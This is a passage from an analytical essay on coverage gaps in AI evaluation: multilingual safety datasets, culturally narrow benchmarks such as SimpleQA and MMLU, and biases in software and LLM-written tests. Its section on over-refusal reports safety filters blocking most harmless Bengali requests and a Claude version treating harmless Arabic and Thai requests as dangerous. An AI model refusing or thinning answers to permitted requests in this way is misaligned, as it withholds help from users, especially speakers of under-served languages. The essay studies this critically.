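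For each slice, one of the auditors filled in a 31-field form. The auditors had started with the datasheet questions and added fields as their first attempts showed what was missing, such as how the items in that language were produced and whether a native speaker had reviewed them. They then checked the answers against the papers' methods sections and the downloadable files, which exposed some of their own mistakes. For example, they had listed one dataset under Hausa because a second-hand description made that seem plausible, but the dataset contained no Hausa.

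Some text that appears to have been written by native speakers was translated. Descriptions of TukaBench, a set of prompts for attacking language models in African languages, imply that native speakers composed it. According to its methods section, the prompts were written in English, machine-translated and then corrected by native speakers. For another resource, UbuntuGuard, experts wrote only the English starting material. Both papers disclose this, but someone relying on a summary would not find out.

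Some of the documented data was missing. The TukaBench paper describes 986 Hausa items, but the download has 300. The NaijaOffens dataset is described as having 17,150 labelled tweets in a folder that doesn't exist. Onuoha and colleagues write that they dropped NaijaOffens for this reason, but their totals still include it as one of seven Hausa slices.

To compare coverage, they sorted the contents into six categories of harm. "Native" here means that people wrote the text in that language.

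| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native |
| Self-harm | None | Translated and adapted | Native |
| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Translated and adapted | Native |
| Misinformation | Translated or synthetic | Native | Translated |

The most worrying rows are self-harm and sexual content, where neither African language has any native data. People often talk about both indirectly, and a prompt translated from English is unlikely to include the euphemisms a Hausa teenager would use. The audit didn't test whether models miss those euphemisms, and a developer couldn't use these datasets to find out.

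Onuoha and colleagues found annotator agreement reported for six of the 25 slices in their audit: two of seven in Hausa, three of ten in Swahili and one of eight in French. French has the lowest reporting rate, although the audit's introduction says agreement is disproportionately unreported for the lowest-resource language in a collection. The two Hausa agreement scores, 0.75 and 0.66, are also higher than any of the Swahili ones. One Hausa team left agreement out for a good reason, to spare annotators from reading more abuse than necessary.

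UbuntuGuard allows the most direct comparison because it put Hausa and Swahili through the same steps. It machine-translated policy documents and conversations, scored the translations automatically and set 70 as the minimum acceptable score. The Swahili policies scored 93.30 and the Hausa policies 66.37, but UbuntuGuard released the Hausa policies anyway. One native speaker per language checked 20 pairs of texts, so agreement between reviewers could not be calculated for Hausa, where it was most needed.

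Onuoha and colleagues conclude that such gaps are "addressable, not inherent". Swahili's success is weak evidence for this, because translation software may be better at Swahili. The Hausa conversations are better evidence. They scored 93.31, so the software can evidently handle Hausa, and the problem is with policy documents.

### Why the gaps only partly follow resources

Only two of the six kinds of gap in the audit, the origin of the text and access to it, widen steadily from French to Swahili to Hausa, so the amount of data in a language doesn't explain everything. French and Swahili each have native data for four of the six harms. Swahili has native misinformation data, which French lacks, because researchers had collected tweets about an election. Four of the Swahili datasets also draw on the same pool of tweets, so Swahili looks better served than it is. The data available in a language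 seems to depend partly on who has worked on that language and what worried them at the time.

The audit has only one language at each resource level, so it can't separate the effect of resources from other differences between Hausa and French. Swahili's place in the middle is also debatable. Two of the audited papers class it as low-resource because it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. By that classification, the audit compares two low-resource languages with one high-resource language.

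Each slice's severity rating is one person's judgement, and nobody measured whether a second person would have agreed. Onuoha and colleagues admit that they criticise others for the same omission. They also found their datasets through citations and targeted searches, which could easily miss work by Hausa-speaking researchers whom English-language papers seldom cite. These limits don't weaken their main point much, since one bad slice in a well-documented collection is enough to show that a collection's headline claims may not hold for every language in it. But they leave open how common such slices are in the thousands of languages the study didn't examine.

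### Known gaps and unknown ones

All 25 slices are in the Latin alphabet, though people also write Hausa in Ajami, a script derived from Arabic. The auditors noticed the omission because their form has a field for script. The datasheet has no such field, and someone who had never heard of Ajami would be unlikely to think of adding one.

The main limit of every dataset documentation form is that its designer has to think of the question and the person filling it in has to know the answer, so it works better for gaps that somebody already suspects. The template in *Data Cards* (2022) goes further than most, with a space for data that the team collected and then excluded. But a team working in a city without trams would never have collected footage of them, so it would have nothing about trams to enter there.

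Labeled Faces in the Wild is a set of 13,233 news photographs released in 2007 for research on face recognition. Gebru and colleagues chose it for a sample datasheet partly because its documentation was unusually good. Yet the original release gave no demographic figures for the people pictured. Other researchers first reported in 2014 that 77.5% of the subjects were men and 83.5% were white. Their shares for white, Black and Asian people add up to 100%, so they counted nobody as belonging to any other group. The creators had also used software to find the faces, so the collection excludes any face the software missed. The datasheet describes this step, but nobody knows whose faces were missed.

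The audit's six harm categories have the same weakness. One set of Hausa prompts is about physical violence against particular individuals. It fits none of the six categories, so it doesn't count toward Hausa's coverage in the table. Onuoha and colleagues at least explain the omission, so readers can disagree with it.

Developers don't need to know what they are missing if they record plain facts that other people can check. If a driving dataset names its cities, a tram driver in Zurich can look up whether any of them has trams. Waymo's public dataset prevents this check by replacing the city names with letters. The data statement for the hate-speech tweets lists all 17 search terms, so readers can see that none of them is about gay or disabled people, even if the researchers didn't notice.

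Bender and Friedman illustrate the benefit with an imagined hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, which adopts an American system that detects disease outbreaks from tweets. The system works badly because one component, trained on edited British and American text, discards most local tweets as "not English". The American developers take a long time to find the cause. The hospital's own staff could have seen the problem before installing the system if that component had come with a data statement.

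Whether documentation shows who and what is missing depends on how specific it is. An outsider can infer little about the gaps from "Graduate and undergraduate students" but a lot from "sixteen people, twelve of them native speakers of Danish only". Someone also has to compare the record with another list. Bender and Friedman suggest comparing data statements with surveys of the world's languages to find those without any data. Onuoha and colleagues did this on a small scale when they looked for native data on six harms in three languages and found it for only ten of the 18 combinations.

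Publishing such facts has drawbacks. Personal details can identify an annotator in a small group, and Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet may expose a company to legal risk. Strict rules could also make the gaps worse. Bender and Friedman imagine a conference that requires detailed data statements and then rejects papers from regions that were already poorly represented, while other researchers reuse old datasets, whose statements they can copy, instead of building new ones.

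A short factual record would avoid much of that burden. Onuoha and colleagues recommend a table with one row per language, showing how much text the dataset has in that language and where the text came from. The people who built the dataset should already know both, and a Hausa speaker could check the Hausa row without reading the rest of the paper.

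## Whose languages, countries and knowledge do tests of language models cover?

A benchmark's coverage also depends on the vantage point of the people who write its questions, and one person's interests can noticeably affect what it covers. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024 to measure how often language models get facts right. It has 128 questions about Colombia, and 117 of those ask when a municipality, such as Sonsón in Antioquia, was founded. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung (2026) trace these 117 questions, about one in 37 of the total, to a single contributor.

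The idea that one person wrote the questions about small Colombian towns is an inference, because OpenAI released no record of who wrote which question. In *SimpleQA Verified*, which presents a cleaned-up version of the benchmark made at Google, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) count 119 such questions in the original and also suspect a single writer, because the questions are so alike. The rules for writers make this plausible. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains that a writer could keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models was wrong. A writer who noticed that the models kept getting small Colombian towns wrong could therefore write many acceptable questions about them. Haas and colleagues also found eight questions about the codes of Indian vehicle registration offices and seven about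 episodes of *South Park*.

The repetition seems to have little effect on the overall score. When Haas and colleagues removed questions that shared a source or closely resembled each other, the benchmark shrank from 4,326 questions to 2,664, but the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 55.1 to 54.4. The repetition matters more when counting questions by country. The audit found 362 questions (8.4%) about the global South, but 234 (5.4%) when Colombia is excluded.

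### Does SimpleQA depend on English archives?

Zahra and colleagues scored every question on six features, including whether it assumes a Western point of view, whether it relies on English sources, whether it allows only one answer, and whether it excludes knowledge passed on by word of mouth. Each feature gets 0 to 2 points, and a higher total (up to 12) means a more culturally narrow question. Software did most of the scoring, and two people checked a sample of 52 questions.

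Every SimpleQA question scored 1 for its sources, which the rubric defines as mostly English with alternatives available. A question that only English archives could answer would have scored 2. The scores therefore don't support the abstract's claim that every SimpleQA question "requires English-language archival verification".

The audit's count of sources is also doubtful. It classifies 39.6% of the 15,401 links as English Wikipedia, 1.0% as Wikipedia in other languages and the remaining 59.4% as other English-language sources. That leaves no links to non-English sources outside Wikipedia, such as a Spanish newspaper or a Colombian town's own website, which is hard to believe.

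For comparison, Zahra and colleagues wrote 50 questions about subjects such as oral traditions and non-Western mathematics. These averaged 0.64 on the rubric, while SimpleQA averaged 1.78. Nearly all of this difference comes from the rubric's point for sources, which every SimpleQA question received but none of the new ones did. On the other five features, SimpleQA averages 0.78. The two human raters agreed less often than chance would predict on two of the six features, even after discussing their differences.

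The simple counts are better evidence than the rubric. Wei and colleagues report that Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the benchmark's 4,326 questions, and every question needs one fixed answer that a written source supports. OpenAI had a good reason to require fixed answers, since software can't easily grade a question whose answer people dispute. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that the benchmark covers only short questions of this kind. The problem is reading the score as a measure of how much a model knows about the world.

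### Who asks the questions on Chatbot Arena?

On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, visitors type whatever they like, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Zahra and colleagues sampled 600 conversations from a collection that the site's researchers published in 2023. English accounted for 76.3% of them and Chinese for 1.8%. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each.

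The audit compares this with English speakers' share of internet users, which it gives as 25.9% and attributes to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Its reference list contains nothing from that agency, only a private website called Internet World Stats. The comparison is also loose, because many people who speak another language at home write to chatbots in English, and not all internet users use chatbots.

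Even so, these problems can't plausibly explain the whole gap. If Arabic speakers are about 5% of internet users, a proportionate sample would have included about 31 conversations in Arabic. The sample is old and is weak evidence of who visits the site today, but it shows that a ranking based on hundreds of thousands of votes can include very few in most of the world's languages.

### American exam questions in 42 languages

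To test a model in another language, developers often translate the English exam questions in MMLU. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, asked 200 people to review 2,850 of these questions, 50 from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, with at least three people reading each one. The reviewers judged that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect.

Of the questions that required regional knowledge, 64.5% were about North America and 20.4% about Europe. Of those that required cultural knowledge, 86.5% were about Western culture, and about three quarters of these required knowledge of the United States. In one whole subject, "moral scenarios", the model has to apply "moral standards in the US".

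Translating the test changes none of this. Singh and colleagues released an improved version in 42 languages, including Hausa and Swahili, but a model that takes the Hausa version still has to answer questions about American history. A high score would show that the model reads Hausa well, but very little about whether it can answer questions about northern Nigeria.

Singh and colleagues also labelled which questions were culturally sensitive, so that developers could report results on them separately. They ranked 14 models on the whole reviewed sample and then on each part. Compared with the whole-sample ranking, an average of 5.7 models changed rank on the culturally sensitive questions, by a total of 7.3 places. On the neutral questions, an average of 3.4 models changed rank, by a total of 3.7 places, so most of the models that moved in either part shifted by only one place.

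Culture may not be the main reason for the difference. Both rankings are compared with the ranking on the whole sample, and 72% of that sample is neutral questions, so the neutral ranking was bound to be closer to it. The two sets also cover different subjects. Humanities make up 56% of the culturally sensitive questions, while science and mathematics make up only 3% of them, compared with 45% of the neutral ones. A model that is good at history and poor at physics would rank higher on the culturally sensitive questions even if it knew no more about any culture than other models. The changes in rank are therefore weak evidence about cultural knowledge, but the count of what the questions are about doesn't depend on those changes.

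### Questions chosen because models fail them

A benchmark stops being useful once every model gets nearly everything right, so its makers often select questions that current models tend to get wrong. The benchmark then reflects those models' weaknesses as well as its writers' vantage point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models A and B each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, including 40 that both get right. If the maker keeps only the 40 questions that A got wrong, A will score zero and B will score 50%, although they scored the same on the full set.

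Filters used in real tests are milder. Wei and colleagues checked whether SimpleQA's questions were hard only for OpenAI's models by testing models from Anthropic, a rival company. They were not, since the best Anthropic model answered 28.9% correctly, compared with 38.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Haas and colleagues used three models from three companies. From each group of similar questions, they preferred one that all three models had got wrong, and at the end they dropped questions that every leading model answered correctly.

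In principle, a filter that keeps the questions models get wrong should help neglected places. Models presumably know less about small towns in northern Nigeria than about those in Ohio, so more questions about Nigeria would survive. But the filter can only select from questions people have proposed, and for SimpleQA people proposed questions about Colombia.

Test makers can also base their questions on what people ask. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test whose questions reflect the interests of many users, remain hard for current models and have answers in Wikipedia. Each condition is sensible. The last, for example, makes it likely that the models had a chance to learn the answer in training. But the conditions exclude questions that matter to a small community, because few users ask them, and local knowledge that nobody has put into Wikipedia.

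Other tests depend on judgments, such as whether a remark is hateful, which raises the question of whose judgment counts as correct. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure this. It asked 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries to judge 600 examples involving hate speech or social norms, then calculated how closely each group's answers matched those of existing datasets and models. The match was closest for Western, white, university-educated and younger people, and weakest for non-binary people and people whose first language was not English. The models are long out of date, but the method can still measure this kind of bias for each group in any labelled dataset.

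### Which languages do safety researchers study?

Safety tests have concentrated on English even more than knowledge tests have. For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 300 papers from the main language technology conferences between 2020 and 2024. Of the relevant papers, 169 studied only English and 49 included another language. Chinese came second, with about a tenth as many papers as English.

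Yong and colleagues describe the gap as growing. The lead of English-only papers did grow, from five papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024, but the whole field grew too. The English-only share of the total was roughly stable, at 76% in 2023 and 77% in 2024.

The survey's own coverage depends on how Yong and colleagues chose papers. They searched abstracts for "safe" or "safety", which would miss a study of Hausa hate speech that used neither word. They also left out other conferences, where they expected to find less variety in languages.

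Most languages other than English appear only in papers that cover many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, appears in a single paper, along with about 30 other languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) criticizes earlier reviews for grouping African languages into a general "low-resource" category, which makes it hard to learn anything specific about Hausa. Half of the English-only papers don't name the language they studied, a habit Bender and Friedman noted in 2018.

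AI companies describe their own tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 leading models with system cards. Twenty of the models supported a wide range of languages, but only five system cards described safety training and red teaming in several languages.

Reports on ability have covered more languages. In 2024, OpenAI tested its o1 model on a version of MMLU professionally translated into 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. The results show how well the model answers exam questions in Yoruba, but not how it would respond to a Yoruba-speaking teenager who mentions self-harm.

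### The same prompt in twelve languages

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tests whether a model's safety depends on the language of the request. Researchers wrote 500 prompts in English about subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics in South Asia. A quarter were harmless controls, such as a question about the capital of Kerala. Native speakers translated the prompts into 12 languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Odia and Punjabi, for a total of 6,000. Ten models responded to all of them, and GPT-4o labelled each response as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

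The headline result is that the labels agreed across languages for only 12.8% of prompts. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri take this to mean that the same prompt gets a different safety judgment in nearly 90% of cases when the language changes. That overstates it, because a prompt counts as consistent only if all 12 versions get the same label. If each version independently got a prompt's usual label 84.3% of the time, all 12 would agree for

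0.843¹² ≈ 12.8%

of prompts, yet two randomly chosen versions would disagree less than 30% of the time. The paper's separate consistency scores for each model are much higher, from 58% for a small model from Mistral to 85% for xAI's Grok-3.

Faulty translations could account for some of the disagreement. Reviewers checked 720 of the 6,000 prompts and replaced 28, or about 4% of those checked. If the unchecked prompts were equally faulty, about a third of the 500 would still have at least one faulty version among the 12, which is enough to break the agreement.

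The labels overlap because the guidelines count an appropriate refusal as "safe" but also have a separate label for refusals. GPT-4o could therefore label two equally good refusals differently. Its labels agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers (kappa of 0.64).

A real difference between languages probably remains. Answers in Hindi and Marathi were more often safe, while Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had more refusals and ambiguous answers. When models were asked whether Brahmins are superior to other castes, GPT-4o labelled their English and Hindi answers unsafe, but their Odia, Telugu and Punjabi answers safe or ambiguous. A developer who tested in only one Indian language would most likely choose Hindi, and so would see one of the better results.

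More generally, some of the safety weaknesses that researchers have found outside English have narrowed, and others persist.

### What do locally written tests add?

*IndicSafe* covers South Asian subjects, but its material was originally written in English. Such mixtures are common. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks. Eight used only material from native speakers, two were fully translated from English, two were synthetic, and the other 25 combined methods.

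Translation is cheap and lets a tester put the same request to a model in many languages, so any difference in the answers suggests an effect of the language. But a translated test covers only harms that the writers of the English version thought of. Mustafa and Wu cite an Indonesian benchmark with seven local categories, including regional separatism and supernatural beliefs, that two widely used harm taxonomies lack. A Bengali benchmark includes questions about good manners during power cuts and the difference between *zakat*, the alms that Islam requires, and voluntary charity.

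Locally written tests also reflect their writers' vantage points. One Arabic benchmark in the review drew on eight countries, but about two thirds of its contributors came from Egypt.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of test to study safety filters, the programs that check requests and answers for harmful content, in seven Southeast Asian languages. One part is translated from English benchmarks. For another, native speakers wrote safe and unsafe requests about local subjects. A third part contains requests for content that encourages things people in a given country should not do. Every item also has an English version, so researchers can separate the effect of the language from that of the subject.

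| Part of the test | GPT-4o, in English | GPT-4o, in Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Translated from English benchmarks | 94.9 | 92.3 |
| Local requests by native speakers | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| Requests to encourage local wrongs | 65.2 | 59.7 |

A perfect filter would score 100. Across all 20 models, scores in each part were about five to six points lower in languages other than English. Subject made a much bigger difference for GPT-4o, which scored about 30 points lower on local wrongs than on translated requests, even in English. A test made up only of translated requests would not have shown this gap.

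GPT-4o did best on the requests that native speakers wrote, so local material isn't always harder. The labels may also partly explain the low scores in the last row. Local annotators disagreed more about these items, for example about whether criticism of the Thai royal family is harmful, which makes it hard for a filter to match the local view. The measure also tends to fall when fewer requests count as harmful.

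### Noticing a local sensitivity

A model can also cause offence without anyone asking it for something harmful. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of recommending chrysanthemums as a thank-you present in France, where people associate them with death. The cultural half of the benchmark has 100 scenarios for each of ten countries, written in one local language per country. In each scenario, a user asks for help with an ordinary task and mentions in passing a plan that would break a local norm or law. In a Turkish one, someone intends to throw away bread, which people there consider disrespectful. The model passes if it points out the problem.

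| Country | Average of ten leading models | Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best overall |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 69.5% | 90.0% |
| South Korea | 59.8% | 89.0% |
| Indonesia | 52.9% | 82.0% |
| Germany | 51.6% | 70.7% |
| Japan | 51.5% | 81.0% |
| Spain | 47.2% | 73.0% |
| France | 46.1% | 67.0% |
| United Arab Emirates | 44.1% | 81.0% |
| Türkiye | 38.5% | 64.0% |
| India | 37.7% | 63.0% |

The amount of text in each language doesn't explain this order, since France comes below Indonesia. Some countries' scenarios may simply be harder than others'. But language plays some part. When Choi and colleagues gave models the scenarios in English, the models noticed more of the sensitivities from countries with non-European languages and fewer of those from European countries.

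Models sometimes lack the relevant knowledge, but they also fail to use knowledge they have. On average, the models recognised the problem 83.2% of the time when a short question was mainly about the questionable plan, but 49.9% of the time when the same plan was a detail in a longer request. A benchmark that asks directly about customs would therefore make models look much more careful than they are in use. Similarly, in the Tempe crash, the car's sensors detected the pedestrian but the software failed to use their data.

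Two native speakers per country selected the sensitivities from a list that a language model had compiled using web search, so the list probably omitted any taboo that nobody has written about online. All the selectors had university degrees, half were co-authors of the paper, and none of the ten countries is in Africa or Latin America.

### Harm that goes unnoticed and help that users don't get

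A safety test that counts only harmful answers rewards a model for refusing everything. Of the 27 safety benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's review, only five systematically measure how often a system rejects harmless requests. In one of those five, a version of Anthropic's Claude gave fewer harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English but was more likely to treat harmless requests in those languages as dangerous.

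Mustafa and Wu describe an extreme case in which filters blocked 87.1% of harmless requests in Bengali and 97.9% of harmless requests that mixed languages. The filters blocked text that was statistically unfamiliar to a model, on the theory that attackers write strange prompts. In effect, they flagged whatever was rare in the training data as suspicious. Bengali has about 230 million native speakers, and many people in South Asia mix languages in everyday speech.

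Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, asked four open models questions that sound dangerous but are not, in English and five other languages. They asked the same questions of versions without safety training and had another model judge which answers were more helpful. In most cases, safety training reduced helpfulness more in the other languages than in English. Chinese speakers got nearly the same protection as English speakers but generally lost more helpfulness.

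On two of the three sets of questions, refusals explained little of this. The models answered, but with less detail and less practical advice. A user who gets a thin answer in Thai can't tell that the English one would have been better, and a developer that counts refusals won't notice either. However, GPT-4o translated the questions, and if a translation lost the harmless meaning of a word, a cautious answer from a safety-trained model would have been partly justified.

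A model may also appear safe only because it failed to interpret the prompt. Choi and colleagues tested 27 country-specific models, many of them small, and found that several rarely gave harmful answers because their replies were often irrelevant or incoherent. They therefore count such replies separately from refusals.

### Do stronger models make local tests unnecessary?

A developer could reply that these problems will go away on their own. Language models learn many languages at once, so what they learn in English carries over to the others, and more of it carries over in better models. On this view, developers would do more good by spending money on improving the model than on writing tests in hundreds of languages.

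Decent evidence supports the reply. The most consistent models in *IndicSafe* were mostly large ones. In the Southeast Asian test, GPT-4o lost 2.6 points on translated requests outside English, while one of Meta's smallest filters lost 8.5. In *XL-SafetyBench*, OpenAI's small GPT-5-mini detected 70% of American sensitivities and an average of 40% elsewhere. The larger GPT-5.4 detected 85% and 62%, reducing the gap from 30 points to 23. Newer models may well have reduced it further.

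But the gap remained in the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which detected 90% of American sensitivities and about 75% of the others. Safety can also carry over between languages when quality doesn't. Yoon and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, whose makers had emphasised broad language support, protected users about equally well in all six languages, but their safety training reduced helpfulness more in the other five than in English. *All Languages Matter* (2023), an early test of ten languages, also found some evidence that English safety training generalises, but not enough to make safety work in other languages unnecessary.

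The reply also depends on the tests it would make unnecessary, because developers know that stronger models do better in Tamil from tests in Tamil. None of these recent safety tests includes Hausa or Swahili, so the claim that stronger models also do better in those languages is an extrapolation. Results from other languages make it more likely, but they can't show how large the remaining gap is in Hausa or Swahili.

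Cost is a fair objection to testing everything everywhere. One African hate-speech dataset in Mustafa and Wu's review needed more than 20 institutions, and another project paid its translators between $19 and $54 an hour. A developer can save money by using translated prompts to check whether an ability carries over to another language, and reserving local writers for subjects that English authors would miss.

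The local part of a test can be small. Choi and colleagues used 100 scenarios per country, built around 20 sensitivities. If a model noticed the problem in all 100, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three, or about 15% if it always notices the problem in either all five scenarios on a sensitivity or none of them. One hundred scenarios are therefore too few to certify a model for use in Türkiye, but they were enough to show that GPT-5.4 missed 48% of the Turkish problems.

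## How do software testers and red teams decide what to look for?

Testers of ordinary software face the same problem as benchmark writers, on a smaller scale. Even a form with two boxes accepts more entries than anyone could try, so the tester has to pick a few. Suppose the form asks for a first name and a surname, and its specification (the written list of what the program should do) requires 1 to 40 letters in each.

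In boundary-value testing, the tester picks inputs at the limits and just beyond them, where programmers often make mistakes such as writing "less than 40" instead of "at most 40". For the surname, the tester would try 0, 1, 40 and 41 letters and expect the form to accept 1 and 40 and reject 0 and 41. The tester needs no data about users, so it doesn't matter how rare a 40-letter surname is.

Many people in Indonesia have only one name, so they can't submit a form that requires a surname. A tester can try an empty surname and still miss this problem by following a specification that wrongly calls for an error message, because the test passes when the error appears.

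Another approach is to test the program the way people will use it. The tester draws up an operational profile, a list of the things users do and how often they do each one, and picks tests in the same proportions. This is a sensible way to make the typical session reliable. But suppose one user in 1,000 has a single name. If the tester draws 500 names in proportion, the chance that none of them is a single name is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. If one user in ten had a single name, 50 tests would almost certainly include one. (Both rates are invented.)

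A profile drawn from existing accounts would be worse still. The form has rejected everyone who left the surname empty, so none of the accounts has only one name. Some people with one name will have typed it twice to get through, and in the records they look like customers with a first name and a surname.

### How programmers pick inputs

Aniche, Treude and Zaidman (2021), in *How Developers Engineer Test Cases*, asked 13 Brazilian developers to think aloud while testing short functions that manipulate text, and then surveyed 72 other developers. The 13 tended to start with simple inputs to get a feel for the function, and they kept their inputs short throughout. They tended to write each new test by copying the previous one and changing it slightly. One developer began with the text "A B C D" and went on to "Aa Bb Cc Dd". Someone who tested the name form this way might go from Ana Silva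 to Ana Souza and write a dozen tests without trying a person with only one name.

The developers also went beyond what was easy to test. Aniche and colleagues counted 48 moments when someone considered a boundary or an exceptional case, and 11 of the 13 developers did so at least once. Two developers skipped extreme values on purpose. One preferred to wait and see whether very large numbers caused trouble in real use, and the other said he would test them if the code belonged to a critical part of the system. Their choice seems reasonable for a function that pads text with spaces.

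Six of the 13 developers decided when to stop testing by consulting a coverage report, which shows how much of the program the tests have run. The report helps find untested code, but it can't show that code is missing. If the program has no code to handle single names, the report can show 100% coverage even though no test includes one. Only three developers systematically went back through the documentation to look for gaps.

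Older experiments found a stronger preference for tests that show a program working. *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (2005), a review, reports about four such tests for every one that challenges the program. In *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (1994), Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues found the same tendency in two experiments with people of varying expertise. In *A controlled experiment on time pressure and confirmation bias*, 42 graduate students designed significantly more tests that agreed with the specification than tests that went against it. Time pressure did not increase the tendency, so haste doesn't seem to be the cause. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of earlier research, links the tendency to more defects in released software.

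A ratio of four to one is not necessarily a mistake, since a form that rejected Ana Silva would be useless. The ratio may also be lower among experienced developers. The 13 Brazilians wrote 117 tests and spent 48 moments on unusual cases, which suggests a better balance, although a moment is not equivalent to a test. A tester who tries to break a program can also end up confirming its designer's assumptions. For example, a tester might leave the surname box empty to try to break the form, then mark the resulting error message as correct.

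### When a language model writes the tests

Language models now write a lot of code and many of the tests for it. A model has read far more code than any one developer, so it might be expected to think of more unusual cases.

Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, used problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems. The benchmark's own standard solutions failed an extended set of tests on 21 problems, and 16 of those failures clearly involved edge cases. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 write two kinds of test for each of the 16. An example-based test gives one input and the expected answer. A property-based test states a rule that should hold for every input, such as that the largest number in a list comes last after sorting, and software generates many inputs to check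 it.

Each kind of test found 11 of the 16 bugs. Nine of those were the same, so together they found 13. Each kind found two bugs that the other missed, which shows how much the results depended on the inputs tried.

| Bug in the function | Example-based tests | Property-based tests |
|---|---|---|
| Takes too long to compute large Fibonacci numbers | Missed: went up to the 35th | Found: went up to the 100th |
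| Checks only some of the keys in a dictionary | Missed: tried a few handmade dictionaries | Found: generated many |
| Treats zero and negative numbers as prime | Found: tried 0, −1 and −7 | Missed: started at 1 |
| Mishandles two spaces at the end of a text | Found: tried exactly that | Missed: never generated it |

With property-based testing, the tester doesn't have to choose each input, but someone still has to choose the range, and here the model chose one that began at 1. Both methods missed the remaining three bugs. Two appeared only with numbers larger than either method tried (the limits were about 1,000), and the third appeared only with a particular pair of small values.

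This test favoured the model because the prompts asked it to handle edge cases and very large inputs. Tanaka and colleagues also removed faulty tests before counting, including 48 of the 468 example-based ones. Sixteen bugs are too few for a reliable detection rate, but the individual misses are informative.

A much larger study with newer models found a similar pattern. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.4, write 14,320 tests for 895 complicated functions from real programs. Among the tests that ran, the models covered missing values in 34.8% of the cases where they were relevant, empty inputs in 38.8% and negative numbers in 23.8%. For inputs that can only be true or false, coverage was above 93%. The models also rarely checked what a program does after an error. Shi and colleagues call this concentration on normal inputs and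 expected outcomes "happy-path bias", which earlier researchers had also seen in people's tests. They used each function's code to identify what its tests should check, so they would not have counted a situation that the programmer had never considered.

Models can write good tests for unusual cases when they know what to look for. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests*, Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash material about 29 real bugs, including their descriptions and fixes. Its tests caught 20 of the bugs, while the projects' existing tests caught five. The comparison favors the model, because the people who wrote the existing tests had not been told about the bugs. The result shows that a model can help a team keep an old bug from returning, but it is little evidence of whether the model would have thought of the bug beforehand. The model's tests ran 88.5% of the lines of code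 and the existing tests ran 84.8%, so a coverage report would have given little sign of the difference in bugs caught.

A model can also mistake a bug for the intended behaviour. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) calls a test "misguided" if it passes on the faulty program and fails on the corrected one. If a model reads the code of the name form, it may well write a test that requires a surname. Anyone who later changes the form to accept single names will see the test fail and may think they have broken something. People also assume that what the code does is what it should do. When they were unsure what a function should do, seven of the 13 Brazilian developers accepted whatever it returned without checking the documentation.

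### Why machine learning relies on held-out data

The tester of a name form can work from a specification. But nobody can write a rule that separates images of pedestrians from all other images, which is why developers use machine learning. Without such a rule, there are no obvious boundaries to test. It is much easier to set aside some of the labelled images and count how many the system gets right.

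Hutchinson and colleagues found that 175 of 195 conference papers that included an evaluation tested a model on data from the same distribution as its training data. Fifty-three papers used data from a different distribution, but at least 33 of those used both.

Most of these papers compare learning methods to find out which is better, and held-out data suits that purpose. If both methods train and test on samples from the same source, a difference in their scores probably comes from the methods. A developer who wants to know whether a product will work in Jakarta has a different question, and Hutchinson and colleagues worry about developers who rely on held-out data to answer it.

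The field once used a wider range of tests. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe a 1986 proposal to test language systems both on a random sample of sentences and on many rewordings of the same sentence. They think researchers came to rely on held-out data alone because statistical methods were successful in the 1990s.

A team can make held-out data more informative by scoring groups of users separately, but it then has to choose the groups, and the data it has influences this choice too. Rostamzadeh and colleagues note that much research on unfair language systems concerns gender, partly because datasets labelled by gender are relatively easy to assemble. Commercial incentives presumably add to the effect. A large market supplies more test data and more revenue, so a team has reason to start there even if the product serves other users worse.

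Companies have struggled for years to decide which fairness problems to look for. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267, and found that the solutions researchers proposed only partly matched the problems product teams had. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on 26 interviews across 23 countries, still concludes that teams need to agree with the people concerned on what fairness means in each setting and how to measure it.

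### Red teaming as a search

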